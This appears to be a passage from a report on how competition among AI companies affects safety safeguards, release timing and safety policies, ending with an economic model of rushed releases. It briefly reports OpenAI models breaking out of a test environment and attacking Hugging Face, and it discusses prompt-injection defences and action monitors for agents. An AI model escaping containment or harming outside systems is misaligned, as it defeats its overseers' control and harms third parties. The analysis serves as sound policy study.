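Anthropic kept working on the problem while access was limited. *Claude in Chrome is generally available* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that no attack in the original test succeeded against the company's newer models. Anthropic then tested harder attacks. The best safeguards from November 2025 had let 16.7% of these through, while the new ones let through none or 0.3%, depending on the model. Anthropic ran these tests on its own product, and attackers will look for methods that the tests don't include.

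The general release also dropped a safeguard, the requirement that users approve every action. Instead, software checked each action against the original request. An accurate automatic check could be safer, because people who have to approve dozens of harmless clicks will probably stop reading them. But someone using a simple checklist would record the change as a company weakening its protections as competition grew. Anthropic let users switch manual approval back on.

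### What surveys of disclosure can tell us

Individual launches may not be representative. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined 30 widely used agents: 5 browser agents, 12 chat products and 13 business tools. They collected what each developer had made public by the end of 2025, then gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries. Only four companies sent substantive comments.

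| Finding | Agents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No internal safety results published | 25 of 30 | 83% |
| No information on third-party testing | 23 of 30 | 77% |
| No documented default of telling people that they are dealing with an AI | 21 of 30 | 70% |
| System card for the agent itself | 4 of 30 | 13% |

The last row matters because much of the danger comes from the system around a model. A model that is safe in conversation may not be safe once it has access to someone's inbox and can make payments. Nine of the developers published capability scores for their agents, often without comparable safety information. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* called disclosure "dangerously lagging".

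The AI Agent Index records only what companies publish, so it can miss testing they have done. Its entry for Comet, Perplexity's browser, lists no third-party testing, although Trail of Bits had audited Comet before its launch. The audit became public in February 2026, too late for the Index to include. Some of the other blank entries may also reflect undisclosed tests. But an undisclosed test can't reassure customers or put pressure on competitors to do the same.

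The Index does not show that rivalry causes companies to disclose less about safety, because it did not measure how much competitive pressure each developer was under. Browser agents, the products in the most publicised race, lacked information in 60% of the safety fields, compared with 66% for business tools. Chat products lacked it in 44%, mainly because the large AI companies, which are competing hardest, disclosed more. Anthropic's Claude Code was the only product with information in all eight safety fields.

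Change over time fits the claim somewhat better. The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI developers on dozens of kinds of disclosure. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), the index found that average transparency has fallen as commercial stakes have risen. But developers were most secretive about training data and computing power. Hiding those from competitors makes business sense, and developers can do it without cutting safety testing.

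The Index did find that almost all of the agents ran on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. A fault in one family could therefore affect many products at once. A small firm that wants to match a rival's agent quickly has a strong reason to use one of these models instead of building its own, so copying rivals can add to this shared risk.

### Agents that keep working

Browser agents usually start when someone gives them a task, while a personal agent can keep running in the background. In October 2025 Perplexity announced Background Assistants, a group of agents that would work through a to-do list while the user did something else, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Perplexity’s Comet Browser Now Available to All*.

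OpenClaw, the agent that made the idea popular, is a free program that people install themselves. It didn't come from a large company, and it spread very quickly in early 2026. Gizmodo's *New Research Shows AI Agents Are Running Wild Online* mentions OpenClaw's impressive abilities and its "major security concerns". OpenAI hired its creator, Peter Steinberger, that February, and by the middle of the year a nonprofit foundation ran the project (Amplifying's *OpenClaw*).

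Corner-cutting hardly describes a new volunteer project, which has little earlier practice to depart from. But such a project can put pressure on companies with stricter rules, since their customers can see what an agent with fewer restrictions can do. OpenAI was interested enough to hire Steinberger, but there is no good evidence so far that it or any other large company weakened a safeguard because of OpenClaw.

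In July 2026 OpenAI released a ChatGPT desktop app that includes a browser and an agent, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI shuts down its Atlas browser after not even a year*. This bundling makes the lag for personal agents harder to calculate than the lag for browsers. Personal agents have grown out of several older products, and companies use the word "agent" for all of them.

### Vibes and Sora

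Meta's Vibes let people make short AI videos, alter other people's and scroll through an endless feed of them. Five days later, OpenAI released its Sora app, which did much the same. Five days is too short to build a video model and a social network, so OpenAI did not copy Vibes after its launch, though it may have known of Meta's plans beforehand.

Meta is more likely to have hurried. It launched Vibes with help from outside suppliers of AI models, including Midjourney, while still developing its own. It may have done this to get ahead of OpenAI, or simply because it liked Midjourney's videos. It is impossible to tell which without Meta's internal schedule.

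Sora's most dangerous feature, which Vibes had not offered, let people record themselves and then appear, with their own face and voice, in videos that others made. OpenAI required their consent first and let them withdraw it later. It also marked the videos as AI-made, published a system card on the day Sora launched, and gave parents some control over teenagers' feeds.

The consent rules had gaps. OpenAI initially allowed videos of many historical figures, who couldn't consent. In mid-October it stopped people from depicting Martin Luther King Jr. after users made disrespectful videos and his estate complained. It also tightened its controls after someone misused the likeness of the actor Bryan Cranston, who thanked the company, according to a headline carried with Reuters' *OpenAI launches AI browser Atlas* (2025).

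OpenAI could have foreseen that people would put dead celebrities in embarrassing videos. A stricter rule at launch would have taken little engineering time, but it would have made the app less entertaining in its first weeks, when OpenAI most wanted attention. OpenAI would have had that motive for a weak rule even without Meta, and no evidence links the rule to the launch of Vibes.

### What waiting cost

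Chrome had far more users than any rival browser, and Google released its agent last. Google showed the feature in September 2025 (Gülen, 2025, *Google details security guardrails for Chrome's new AI agents*) and published the security design in December. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a separate model that approves or rejects each proposed action using only a summary of it, with no access to the untrusted page. Google also offered outside researchers up to $20,000 for finding serious security holes.

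Google's *The new era of browsing* then introduced the agent in January 2026 to paying subscribers in the United States. The agent needed confirmation before it made purchases or posted on social media. Parker says Google started with a simpler version of one planned barrier, which limits the websites an agent can reach.

The delay seems to have harmed Google very little. Shares in its parent company were down 2.6% on the afternoon that Atlas launched, Reuters reported, but a single day's price is better evidence of investors' nerves than of lost users. On 9 July 2026, OpenAI said that it would close Atlas (Android Authority's *OpenAI is shutting down the ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026)). It moved some of the features into a Google Chrome extension, according to BGR's *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*. OpenAI's 99-day lead over Google did not bring it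 a lasting place in the browser market, though what it learned may have helped with the desktop app.

Apple waited much longer. In June 2024 it announced a new version of its assistant, Siri, that would draw on a person's messages and calendar and take actions inside apps. In March 2025 it postponed these features, saying they would take longer than it had thought. Its software chief, Craig Federighi, later said the first version hadn't been reliable enough. An assistant with that much access would also be an attractive target for prompt injection, but Apple cited quality, so this is not a clear case of a company putting safety first.

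Customers sued Apple for advertising features that they didn't get, and in January 2026 Apple and Google announced that Google's Gemini models would help run the new Siri. Depending on a competitor's technology is a disadvantage, but Apple's iPhone revenue still reached a record in the last quarter of 2025, even though the new Siri hadn't been released. People don't give up a phone as easily as they try a new chatbot, so Apple had time that a startup wouldn't have had. Apple could have avoided the lawsuits by not announcing the features until they worked.

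## 2025 to 2026: safety policies that depend on what rivals do

Apple postponed the Siri features only after announcing them. For the most serious dangers, AI companies have published rules in advance for when they would hold back a model, and several of these rules depend on what competitors do.

An early policy of this kind favoured cooperation. In its charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence first, and to help it instead, as Felstead recalls in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025). The newer policies deal with careless rivals.

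### OpenAI's clause about careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers models' ability to help make biological or chemical weapons, to hack, and to speed up AI research. OpenAI promises not to release a model that reaches the "High" level in any of these areas until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. A model at the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development. The framework defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, so it barely applies to flattery or romantic role-play.

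If another developer reaches one of these levels without comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". It sets four conditions:

1. OpenAI has rigorously confirmed what the rival did.
2. The change doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
3. OpenAI publicly acknowledges the change.
4. OpenAI's safeguards remain more protective than the rival's, and it shares information to prove this.

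The reasoning is that strict safeguards achieve less when a dangerous user can use a rival's model instead. For example, if OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to misuse a model and a rival's stop only 60%, someone who tries each model once succeeds with probability 1 − 0.99 × 0.6, or about 41%. If OpenAI loosens its safeguards so that they stop 90%, the probability rises to 46%. Most of the danger comes from the rival either way, but OpenAI's change still adds five percentage points. OpenAI decides whether that increase is "meaningful".

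The last condition prevents one kind of race to the bottom. It requires a company to stay stricter than its most careless rival, so if every company followed it, none could start the race. But a company that didn't follow it could weaken its safeguards first, and the others could then weaken theirs until they were only slightly stricter.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions less visibly. When an internal committee judges whether a model's safeguards are good enough, it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. The four conditions don't apply to that judgment, although OpenAI promises to publish its reasoning for major releases.

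Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. OpenAI has not announced using it. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* applied the same framework to a new model, Astra, and concluded that Astra needed stronger safeguards because it was the first model to reach the Critical level in hacking. OpenAI was already rewriting the framework by then, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

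Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, wrote in the February 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organizations adopted similar ones. Under its *Frontier AI Framework*, from the same month, Meta assesses whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. If a rival has already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's may no longer meet that criterion.

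### Anthropic's new policy

Anthropic used to make a firmer promise. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company would pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level of danger. In October 2024, Anthropic added an exception in a footnote, which allowed it to lower its requirements if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

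On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. The current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own, and calls this a collective action problem. It argues that if one company paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research.

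Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". It was therefore responding to what it expected rivals to do when it changed its policy, as a company might rush a product because it expects a competitor's launch.

An appendix lists three promises that depend on what competitors do. The first two concern "highly capable" models, which could replace all of Anthropic's researchers and research engineers at a competitive cost, or greatly speed up AI progress.

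| What Anthropic knows | What it promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can contain the risk | To delay until its own protection is at least as good |
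| Strong evidence that a competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

The table has no row for a close race against a careless competitor, the situation in which public knowledge of capabilities is most dangerous in Armstrong and colleagues' model. It also has no row for doubt about competitors, which will be common. If Anthropic were 90% confident in each of four competitors, and its judgments were independent, it would be only 66% confident in all four.

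OpenAI must keep its full safeguards until it has confirmed that a rival is careless, whereas Anthropic promises to delay only once it has good evidence that its rivals are either far behind or careful. Anthropic has therefore not promised to delay when it is unsure about its rivals, which makes its new promises weaker in practice than they look. However, it says it would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too, and it has taken on new duties, such as publishing regular reports on its models' risks and having outsiders review some of them.

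Max Tegmark, head of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, argued in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that AI companies were to blame for the race because they had stalled regulation for years. He rejected the idea that Anthropic was merely reacting to circumstances. "All of [the AI labs] succumb to the incentives," he said.

Anthropic's argument depends on whether its progress pushes competitors to hurry. If it does, Anthropic speeds up the race by staying in it to keep its influence. Otherwise, a pause would mostly give up that influence. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a team never makes a race safer when all the teams know each other's capabilities, but the model leaves out the safety research that a careful company could share.

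Customers may also reward restraint more than Anthropic's reasoning suggests. Around the time of the policy change, Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours. But Anthropic's app rose to the top of Apple's download chart. The dispute was over uses of AI that many people find alarming, so the app's rise doesn't prove that customers would wait for a product while a company tested it.

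The policy change is unusually good evidence of motive, because Anthropic itself gives competitors as a reason for it. It is much weaker evidence that products lost safeguards, since Anthropic kept its existing protections against biological and chemical weapons, and no model is known to have come out with fewer safeguards because of the new text. Anthropic also rewrote the policy because it had found fixed lists of required controls too rigid for future models whose abilities it couldn't predict.

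### Two warnings and a release schedule

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Months earlier, two employees had written to top executives because they worried that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a New York Times story carried by Business Standard. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so the models could come out on time. The employees said OpenAI added no security measures.

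OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri responded that the company takes every security report and concern seriously and has channels for staff to raise them, according to *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视*, a Chinese summary of the story (杨, 2026). He acknowledged that OpenAI needed to improve faster and said it had slowed some of its AI development.

OpenAI had already admitted in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that its earlier monitoring focused on the work it considered riskiest and did not cover every run in which a model could use tools. This supports the employees' description of the gap, but not their account of why it remained.

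The emails are strong evidence that executives put a deadline ahead of a safeguard staff had asked for, but, as reported, they don't mention a rival. A company without competitors also has release dates, because customers and investors are waiting for the product and other teams have planned around those dates.

The only person in the story who mentioned competitors was an outsider, Joshua Saxe, an executive at an AI security firm. He said that OpenAI's security was what one would expect from a lab more intent on beating rivals than on protecting its own systems. His opinion is informed, but he wasn't present when the executives made their decision.

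Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about security before the company released ChatGPT in late 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The race to release chatbots began later, so it can't explain those early lapses, but it may explain why OpenAI took so long to fix them.

### Companies that slowed down

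After the attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. The new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI later said the pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026).

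Anthropic's decision in November is a better counterexample because no incident prompted it, whereas a company that stops after a public disaster is partly repairing its reputation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model in its own research on AI capabilities.

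Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. This is the most important of the three steps for judging whether fear of rivals always outweighs safety, because a company that keeps a finished product off the market gives competitors a chance to win its customers. None of the promises in the appendix clearly required the pause, so Anthropic went beyond its written policy.

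The training delay may have achieved less than it appears to. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, estimated in December 2026 that it would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of two or three days. Anthropic continued to run smaller experiments, and its competitors were free to keep training.

Anthropic may also have had other motives. It was preparing to sell shares to the public and had recently activated part of its scaling policy, according to a Financial Times story summarised in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The Future of Life Institute was accusing it of racing towards AI that builds its own successors. A voluntary delay could reassure investors and critics, and it made Amodei's call for new laws more credible. These motives would explain why caution can sometimes benefit a company, but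 the delay was real whatever the motive.

At least one competitor criticized such restraint. In an interview about Muse, Meta's new personal agent, Mark Zuckerberg complained that some labs were training more advanced models without releasing them, which he called "quite dangerous". The Next Web's *Zuckerberg tells Sources labs holding back AI models is ‘quite dangerous’* quotes him as saying he is more worried about a few companies controlling powerful AI. He may believe this, but the argument is also useful to Meta, whose products reach billions of people.

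### Who copies safeguards, and why

Safeguards other than parental controls have also spread between companies. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI notes that its reports on models' capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped it decide which dangers to track. Anthropic's third promise makes this kind of copying a rule. Muse also fits the pattern, though Meta may have arrived at its safeguards independently. By Zuckerberg's account, Muse starts with read-only access to email, and separate agents watch for prompt injection and call for human review before payments. OpenAI and Anthropic had already put similar limits on their browser agents.

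Rivalry, lawsuits or laws could each explain such copying. If rivalry causes it, a company should act soon after a competitor does, even when nobody is threatening it. If lawsuits cause it, the companies being sued should act first. If a law causes it, companies should act as the law takes effect, and their new measures should follow its wording.

Companies adopted safety frameworks partly through imitation and partly under political pressure. Anthropic published the first version of its safety policy in September 2023, when no law required one. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised governments that they would publish frameworks, and Meta published its own nine months later. Legislators then drew on the frameworks, which GovAI describes as a foundation for California's and New York's laws on advanced AI and for the European Union's AI Act.

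The effect of those laws is easiest to see at OpenAI. The company wrote its May 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with the Californian and European rules, and it still uses the Preparedness Framework for its own approach.

| | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Why OpenAI wrote it | Voluntary | To meet legal requirements |
| Severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion in damage, from one incident |
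| Manipulation of people by AI | Dropped as a category | Included as a category |

A year after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own framework, the legal document brought back a similar danger. The law can explain that reversal more easily than pressure from competitors can. The new category still has little detail, because OpenAI says it is in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. But the legal document also bars OpenAI from releasing a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, with no exception in that passage for what a rival has done.

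Legal pressure on each company explains its protections for teenagers better than copying does, though rivals may have influenced the design of the controls. Character.AI announced parental controls in December 2024, two months after a mother sued it over her son's suicide, and launched the first of them in March 2025. OpenAI introduced its controls in September 2025, a month after Adam Raine's family sued. Meta announced its own in October, when regulators were already investigating it.

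### Asking rivals to accept the same terms

Meta's settlement with state attorneys general over young users binds only Meta. Zuckerberg said Meta was limiting teenagers' use first and wanted YouTube and TikTok to sign the same terms. He argued that if they didn't, restricting Instagram would just send teenagers to its rivals.

Suppose the limits cut a teenager's time on Instagram by 30 minutes a day, and the teenager spends 20 of those minutes on TikTok instead. Meta loses 30 minutes of advertising, but total scrolling falls by only 10 minutes. With the same limits on every app, total scrolling would fall by more, and Meta wouldn't lose teenagers to TikTok. Zuckerberg's argument is self-interested, but it may also be correct. The judge in New Mexico had a similar worry when he declined to restrict autoplay on Meta's apps alone.

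TikTok and YouTube have little reason to sign voluntarily, because staying out while Meta keeps the limits is like being the only one to cut safeguards in the prisoner's dilemma. They are more likely to sign if they expect to lose in court otherwise.

OpenAI also wants an agreement among AI developers. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to prove that their safeguards work before passing each limit.

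Such an agreement needs a measure that every company can apply to its models. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested perplexity a week earlier, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *p*<sub>*i*</sub> to the *i*th word that actually appears in a text of *N* words, then

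perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) · Σ ln *p*<sub>*i*</sub>)

A model that gives the right word a probability of 1/2 in one place and 1/8 in another has a perplexity of 4 over the two words, as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words each time. Better models have lower perplexity.

The advantage is that several companies could run the same test on the same hidden text. But a model's perplexity doesn't measure how dangerous the model is or how well its safeguards work. Reinforcement learning can make a model a much better hacker without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI proposes combining perplexity with other tests, but has not yet said where the first limit should be or what evidence would allow a company to go past it.

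### What competitors may agree to

An agreement to slow down could also be illegal. American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds almost automatically, including agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output. They judge most others by weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. If several AI companies promised each other to delay their next models, a court might treat that as an agreement to limit output.

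Such an agreement may be illegal even if the companies mean well. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and unsafe construction, but the court rejected the defence that competition itself was dangerous. That defence closely resembles the argument that AI companies need to race less.

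Courts have a reason to be suspicious of agreements among rivals, which can also weaken safeguards by ensuring that no company has to compete on safety. In 1969 the US government accused the large American carmakers of conspiring to hold back equipment that would reduce pollution. The carmakers settled the case without admitting guilt.

Some kinds of cooperation carry much less legal risk. Felstead lists joint safety tests, accident reports, shared safety research and common technical standards, which all leave companies free to compete on products. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models. Felstead also lists an agreed pause when a model crosses a danger threshold, but this is the hardest to defend. Companies that told each other their launch dates to coordinate would be sharing commercially sensitive information.

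Felstead argues that the mere possibility of an antitrust case may discourage useful cooperation, even if the companies would win it. Until 2024 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had joint guidelines that recognized the benefits of some collaboration between competitors. That year Anthropic asked regulators to clarify which kinds of joint safety work were allowed.

Competitors are clearly allowed to ask for a law together, because American courts generally protect lobbying from antitrust claims. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Tools for checking what each company is doing could be enough in a stag hunt, but penalties would also be needed in a prisoner's dilemma.

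Amodei's November proposals would compel companies to do more. He wants laws that require the most advanced developers to assess their models' risks, accept outside tests and let evaluators work inside the company. The government could block risky training. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. He doesn't support a general pause.

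Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called the plan "regulatory capture". The term means that an industry has shaped regulation to benefit itself, which a company can do by supporting rules that its smaller competitors can't afford to follow.

The charge is plausible for some of these rules. Hiring evaluators and passing outside tests costs a large company a small part of its budget. A waiting period might also help whoever is ahead, since two companies a month apart would both wait and remain a month apart. But a company whose AI is good enough to speed up its own research could use that month to extend its lead, and a mandatory wait would take away some of this advantage. Anthropic would lose some of this advantage too. It also recommends in its scaling policy that smaller developers be spared unnecessary work.

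Sacks's objection is weaker if the rules cover only the few companies that can build dangerous models, because the rules then mostly burden the companies asking for them. Foreign competitors are a harder problem. An American law would remove the pressure that American companies put on each other to cut safety, but Chinese developers could continue without waiting 60 days, and American companies could cite them as a reason to weaken the rule.

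## 2026: a model of release driven by fear of missing out

A company may rush a release because it expects a rival to release, even if the rival would also prefer to wait. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) presents an economic model of this problem in which two firms can both release too early, although both would earn more by testing first. Under other conditions, both wait too long.

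### Two firms and two periods

Each firm has an AI product that may be unsafe. It can release the product in period 1, or spend period 1 testing it and then decide whether to release it in period 2. A safe product earns 1 per period if it has the market to itself. An unsafe product causes an accident in the period it is released, and its maker then withdraws it and pays for part of the harm. If both firms release in the same period, each has half the market, so each gets half the profit if its product is safe and pays half the liability if it isn't.

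| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the first example |
|---|---|---|
| *λ* | Probability that a firm's product is unsafe | 0.2 |
| *L* | Liability for an unsafe product | 5 |
| *δ* | Weight of period 2 compared with period 1 | 1 |
| *β* | Probability that testing finds a fault that exists | 1 |
| *ρ* | Correlation between the two products' risks | 0.5 |
| *k* | Early firm's share in period 2 if its rival releases later | 0.6, 0.7 or 0.8 |

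Testing never raises a false alarm. If *ρ* is 0, the safety of one product gives no information about the other, and if *ρ* is 1, either both are safe or neither is. The share *k* is always above one half, which is the first-mover advantage. Choi and colleagues attribute it partly to switching costs and to early users' data, which a company can use to improve its product.

In the model, a firm has two possible incentives to release early, each measured as a difference between payoffs. The preemption incentive is what the firm gets by releasing early while its rival waits, minus what it gets if both wait. The fear-of-missing-out incentive is what it gets if both release early, minus what it gets by waiting while its rival releases early. The firm releases early when the incentive that applies to its rival's choice is positive.

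### When both firms rush

The simplest case is a perfect test (*β* = 1). A firm that waits then releases its product only if it is safe, so it never pays liability. A firm that releases early and alone expects to earn

*E*<sub>s</sub> = (1 − *λ*) − *λL*

in period 1. In the example this is 0.8 − 1, or −0.2. A firm without a rival would therefore wait. It would earn 0.8 on average in period 2 and avoid the expected loss of 0.2 in period 1.

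With a rival, being early also affects how the firms divide the market later. This matters only if both products are safe, because otherwise at most one firm is left. The probability that both are safe is (1 − *λ*)² + *ρλ*(1 − *λ*), or 0.72 in the example. In that case the early firm gets a share of *k* instead of one half, so the expected gain from going first is

*E*<sub>p</sub> = *δ*[(1 − *λ*)² + *ρλ*(1 − *λ*)](*k* − ½)

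The preemption incentive is *E*<sub>s</sub> + *E*<sub>p</sub>. The fear-of-missing-out incentive is *E*<sub>s</sub>/2 + *E*<sub>p</sub>, because a firm that releases alongside its rival has only half the market in period 1 and bears half the expected loss. When early release loses money, a firm therefore has more reason to release early if its rival does too.

If *E*<sub>s</sub> is negative, there are three possible results:

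- If *E*<sub>p</sub> is larger than |*E*<sub>s</sub>|, each firm releases early whatever the other does.
- If *E*<sub>p</sub> is between |*E*<sub>s</sub>|/2 and |*E*<sub>s</sub>|, there are two equilibria. Both firms release early or both wait, depending on what each expects of the other.
- If *E*<sub>p</sub> is smaller than |*E*<sub>s</sub>|/2, both wait.

In the example, these thresholds are 0.1 and 0.2, and small changes in the early firm's later share lead to all three results:

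| *k* | *E*<sub>p</sub> | Preemption incentive | Fear-of-missing-out incentive | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.072 | −0.128 | −0.028 | Both wait |
| 0.7 | 0.144 | −0.056 | 0.044 | Both wait or both rush |
| 0.8 | 0.216 | 0.016 | 0.116 | Both rush |

If both wait, each firm has a 72% chance of sharing the market and an 8% chance of having it to itself, for an average of 0.44. If both rush, each earns the same in period 2 but loses 0.1 in period 1, which leaves 0.34. These two payoffs are the same for every *k*, because neither firm has a lead. At *k* = 0.7, the full set of payoffs is:

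| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0.44, 0.44 | 0.296, 0.384 |
| A releases early | 0.384, 0.296 | 0.34, 0.34 |

This is a stag hunt, in which trust can be enough to keep both firms from rushing. Firm A should wait if it thinks B is more than 44% likely to wait. Even a false rumour that B is about to launch could push A's estimate below that level. Choi and colleagues call the bad equilibrium, in which both firms rush, a "FOMO-driven race to the bottom". At *k* = 0.8 the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each firm does better by rushing even if it trusts the other to wait.

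A rival can therefore make a firm release a product it would otherwise have tested first, even when executives at both firms judge the risks correctly. But the model combines the last two links of the chain, because in it releasing early always means skipping the test. A real company can launch earlier and still run its tests, perhaps by putting more people on them.

### Imperfect tests

Waiting is less useful if tests miss some faults. In the example, a firm without a rival earns 0.8 − (1 − *β*) on average if it waits, because it may still release an unsafe product in period 2. If its test catches fewer than 80% of faults, it earns more by releasing immediately, which yields 0.6. An early release in that case is not evidence of a race, because the firm would have released early even without competition.

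Better tests can also turn a sensible early release into a race to the bottom. Suppose the two products have identical risks (*ρ* = 1) and *k* is 0.7. With a test that catches 80% of faults, each firm earns 0.30 if both release early but only 0.22 if both wait. With a test that catches 95%, each would earn about 0.35 if both waited. Yet each still does better by releasing early, whatever the other does, so both end up with 0.30. With a perfect test, there are two equilibria again. Better tests therefore aren't always enough, because firms also need a reason to take the time to use them.

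Choi and colleagues also examine what happens as products become more dangerous. They set *L* and *δ* to 1, so liability equals one period's profit. If *k* is 0.8, a race to the bottom can occur when the probability that a product is unsafe is between 50% and about 62%. Between 62% and 73%, the firms may instead release later than is best for them jointly. Above 73%, no firm releases early, and the firms wouldn't choose to even if they decided together.

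Those percentages are far too high for an ordinary chatbot feature. With liability this low, early release loses money only if the product is more likely to be unsafe than safe. In the first example, a race can happen at a 20% risk because liability is higher. But the order of the results makes sense, because the race is a problem when early release loses a little money, and a bigger loss would outweigh the advantage of going first.

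### Waiting for a rival to find the faults

When tests are imperfect, a firm can learn something by letting its rival release first, which economists call free-riding. If the products have similar risks, the rival's release serves as a second test, and the rival bears the losses from any accident.

Suppose again that the risks are identical and that tests catch 80% of faults, but that going first brings almost no lasting advantage (*k* = 0.51):

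| | B waits | B releases early |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | 0.22, 0.22 | 0.392, 0.208 |
| A releases early | 0.208, 0.392 | 0.30, 0.30 |

Each firm does better by waiting, whatever the other does, so both wait and get 0.22 each. They would get 0.30 each if both released early. Choi and colleagues call this insufficient entry. Like a race to the bottom, it is a prisoner's dilemma, but it leads firms to wait rather than rush.

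With a slightly larger first-mover advantage, only one firm releases early. At *k* = 0.55, the follower earns more than the leader (0.36 versus 0.24) because it sees whether the product is safe before taking any risk. OpenAI's Atlas browser may have benefited similarly from Brave's discovery of the flaw in Perplexity's Comet.

In the model, firms keep their test results private, but sharing them might be a safer way to learn from a rival. If two firms with identical risks shared their results, and each test independently caught 80% of faults, both tests would miss a fault only 4% of the time. Each firm would then earn 0.38 by waiting, more than the 0.30 it would earn if both released early. This calculation extends the example and isn't one of Choi and colleagues' results, and real tests may miss the same faults. Still, it suggests that sharing test results could reduce both free-riding and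 the need to use customers as testers.

### Liability and other remedies

The payoffs so far are only the firms'. Let *C* be what consumers gain in each period from a safe product, beyond the firm's profit of 1, and let *D* be the total harm from an unsafe one. Society then gains 1 + *C* or loses *D*, while the firm gains 1 or loses *L*. A firm without a rival makes the same choices as society would if the two ratios are equal, which gives

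*L* = *D*/(1 + *C*)

If *C* is 1 and *D* is 10, the right liability is 5, half the harm. Making the firm liable for all the harm would delay release too much. For example, if a product has a 15% chance of being unsafe, society expects to gain 0.85 × 2 − 0.15 × 10, or 0.2, from its release in period 1. A firm with a liability of 5 expects to gain 0.1 and would release it, but one with a liability of 10 expects to lose 0.65 and would wait.

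The arithmetic is sound, but the reasoning assumes that a benefit to one person can make up for harm to another. A parent whose child has been hurt by a chatbot might reasonably reject it. The reasoning also assumes that firms capture only part of a product's benefits. If *C* were 0, the firm should pay for all the harm.

The same rule makes the two firms' joint interest match society's, but it doesn't stop them from racing. In the first example with *k* = 0.8, the rule sets liability at 5 if *C* is 1 and *D* is 10, yet both firms rush. Society gets 1.36 instead of the 1.76 it would get if both waited. Raising liability above 5.08 creates a second equilibrium in which both wait, and above 6.16 both firms always wait. But a liability that high would make a firm without a rival hold back the product with a 15% risk, which society would rather have immediately.

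Choi and colleagues find that if the possible harm is large enough and the two periods matter about equally, society does best when neither firm releases early. If period 2 matters much more than period 1, early release can be better, because an imperfect test may miss a fault and the accident would then happen in period 2.

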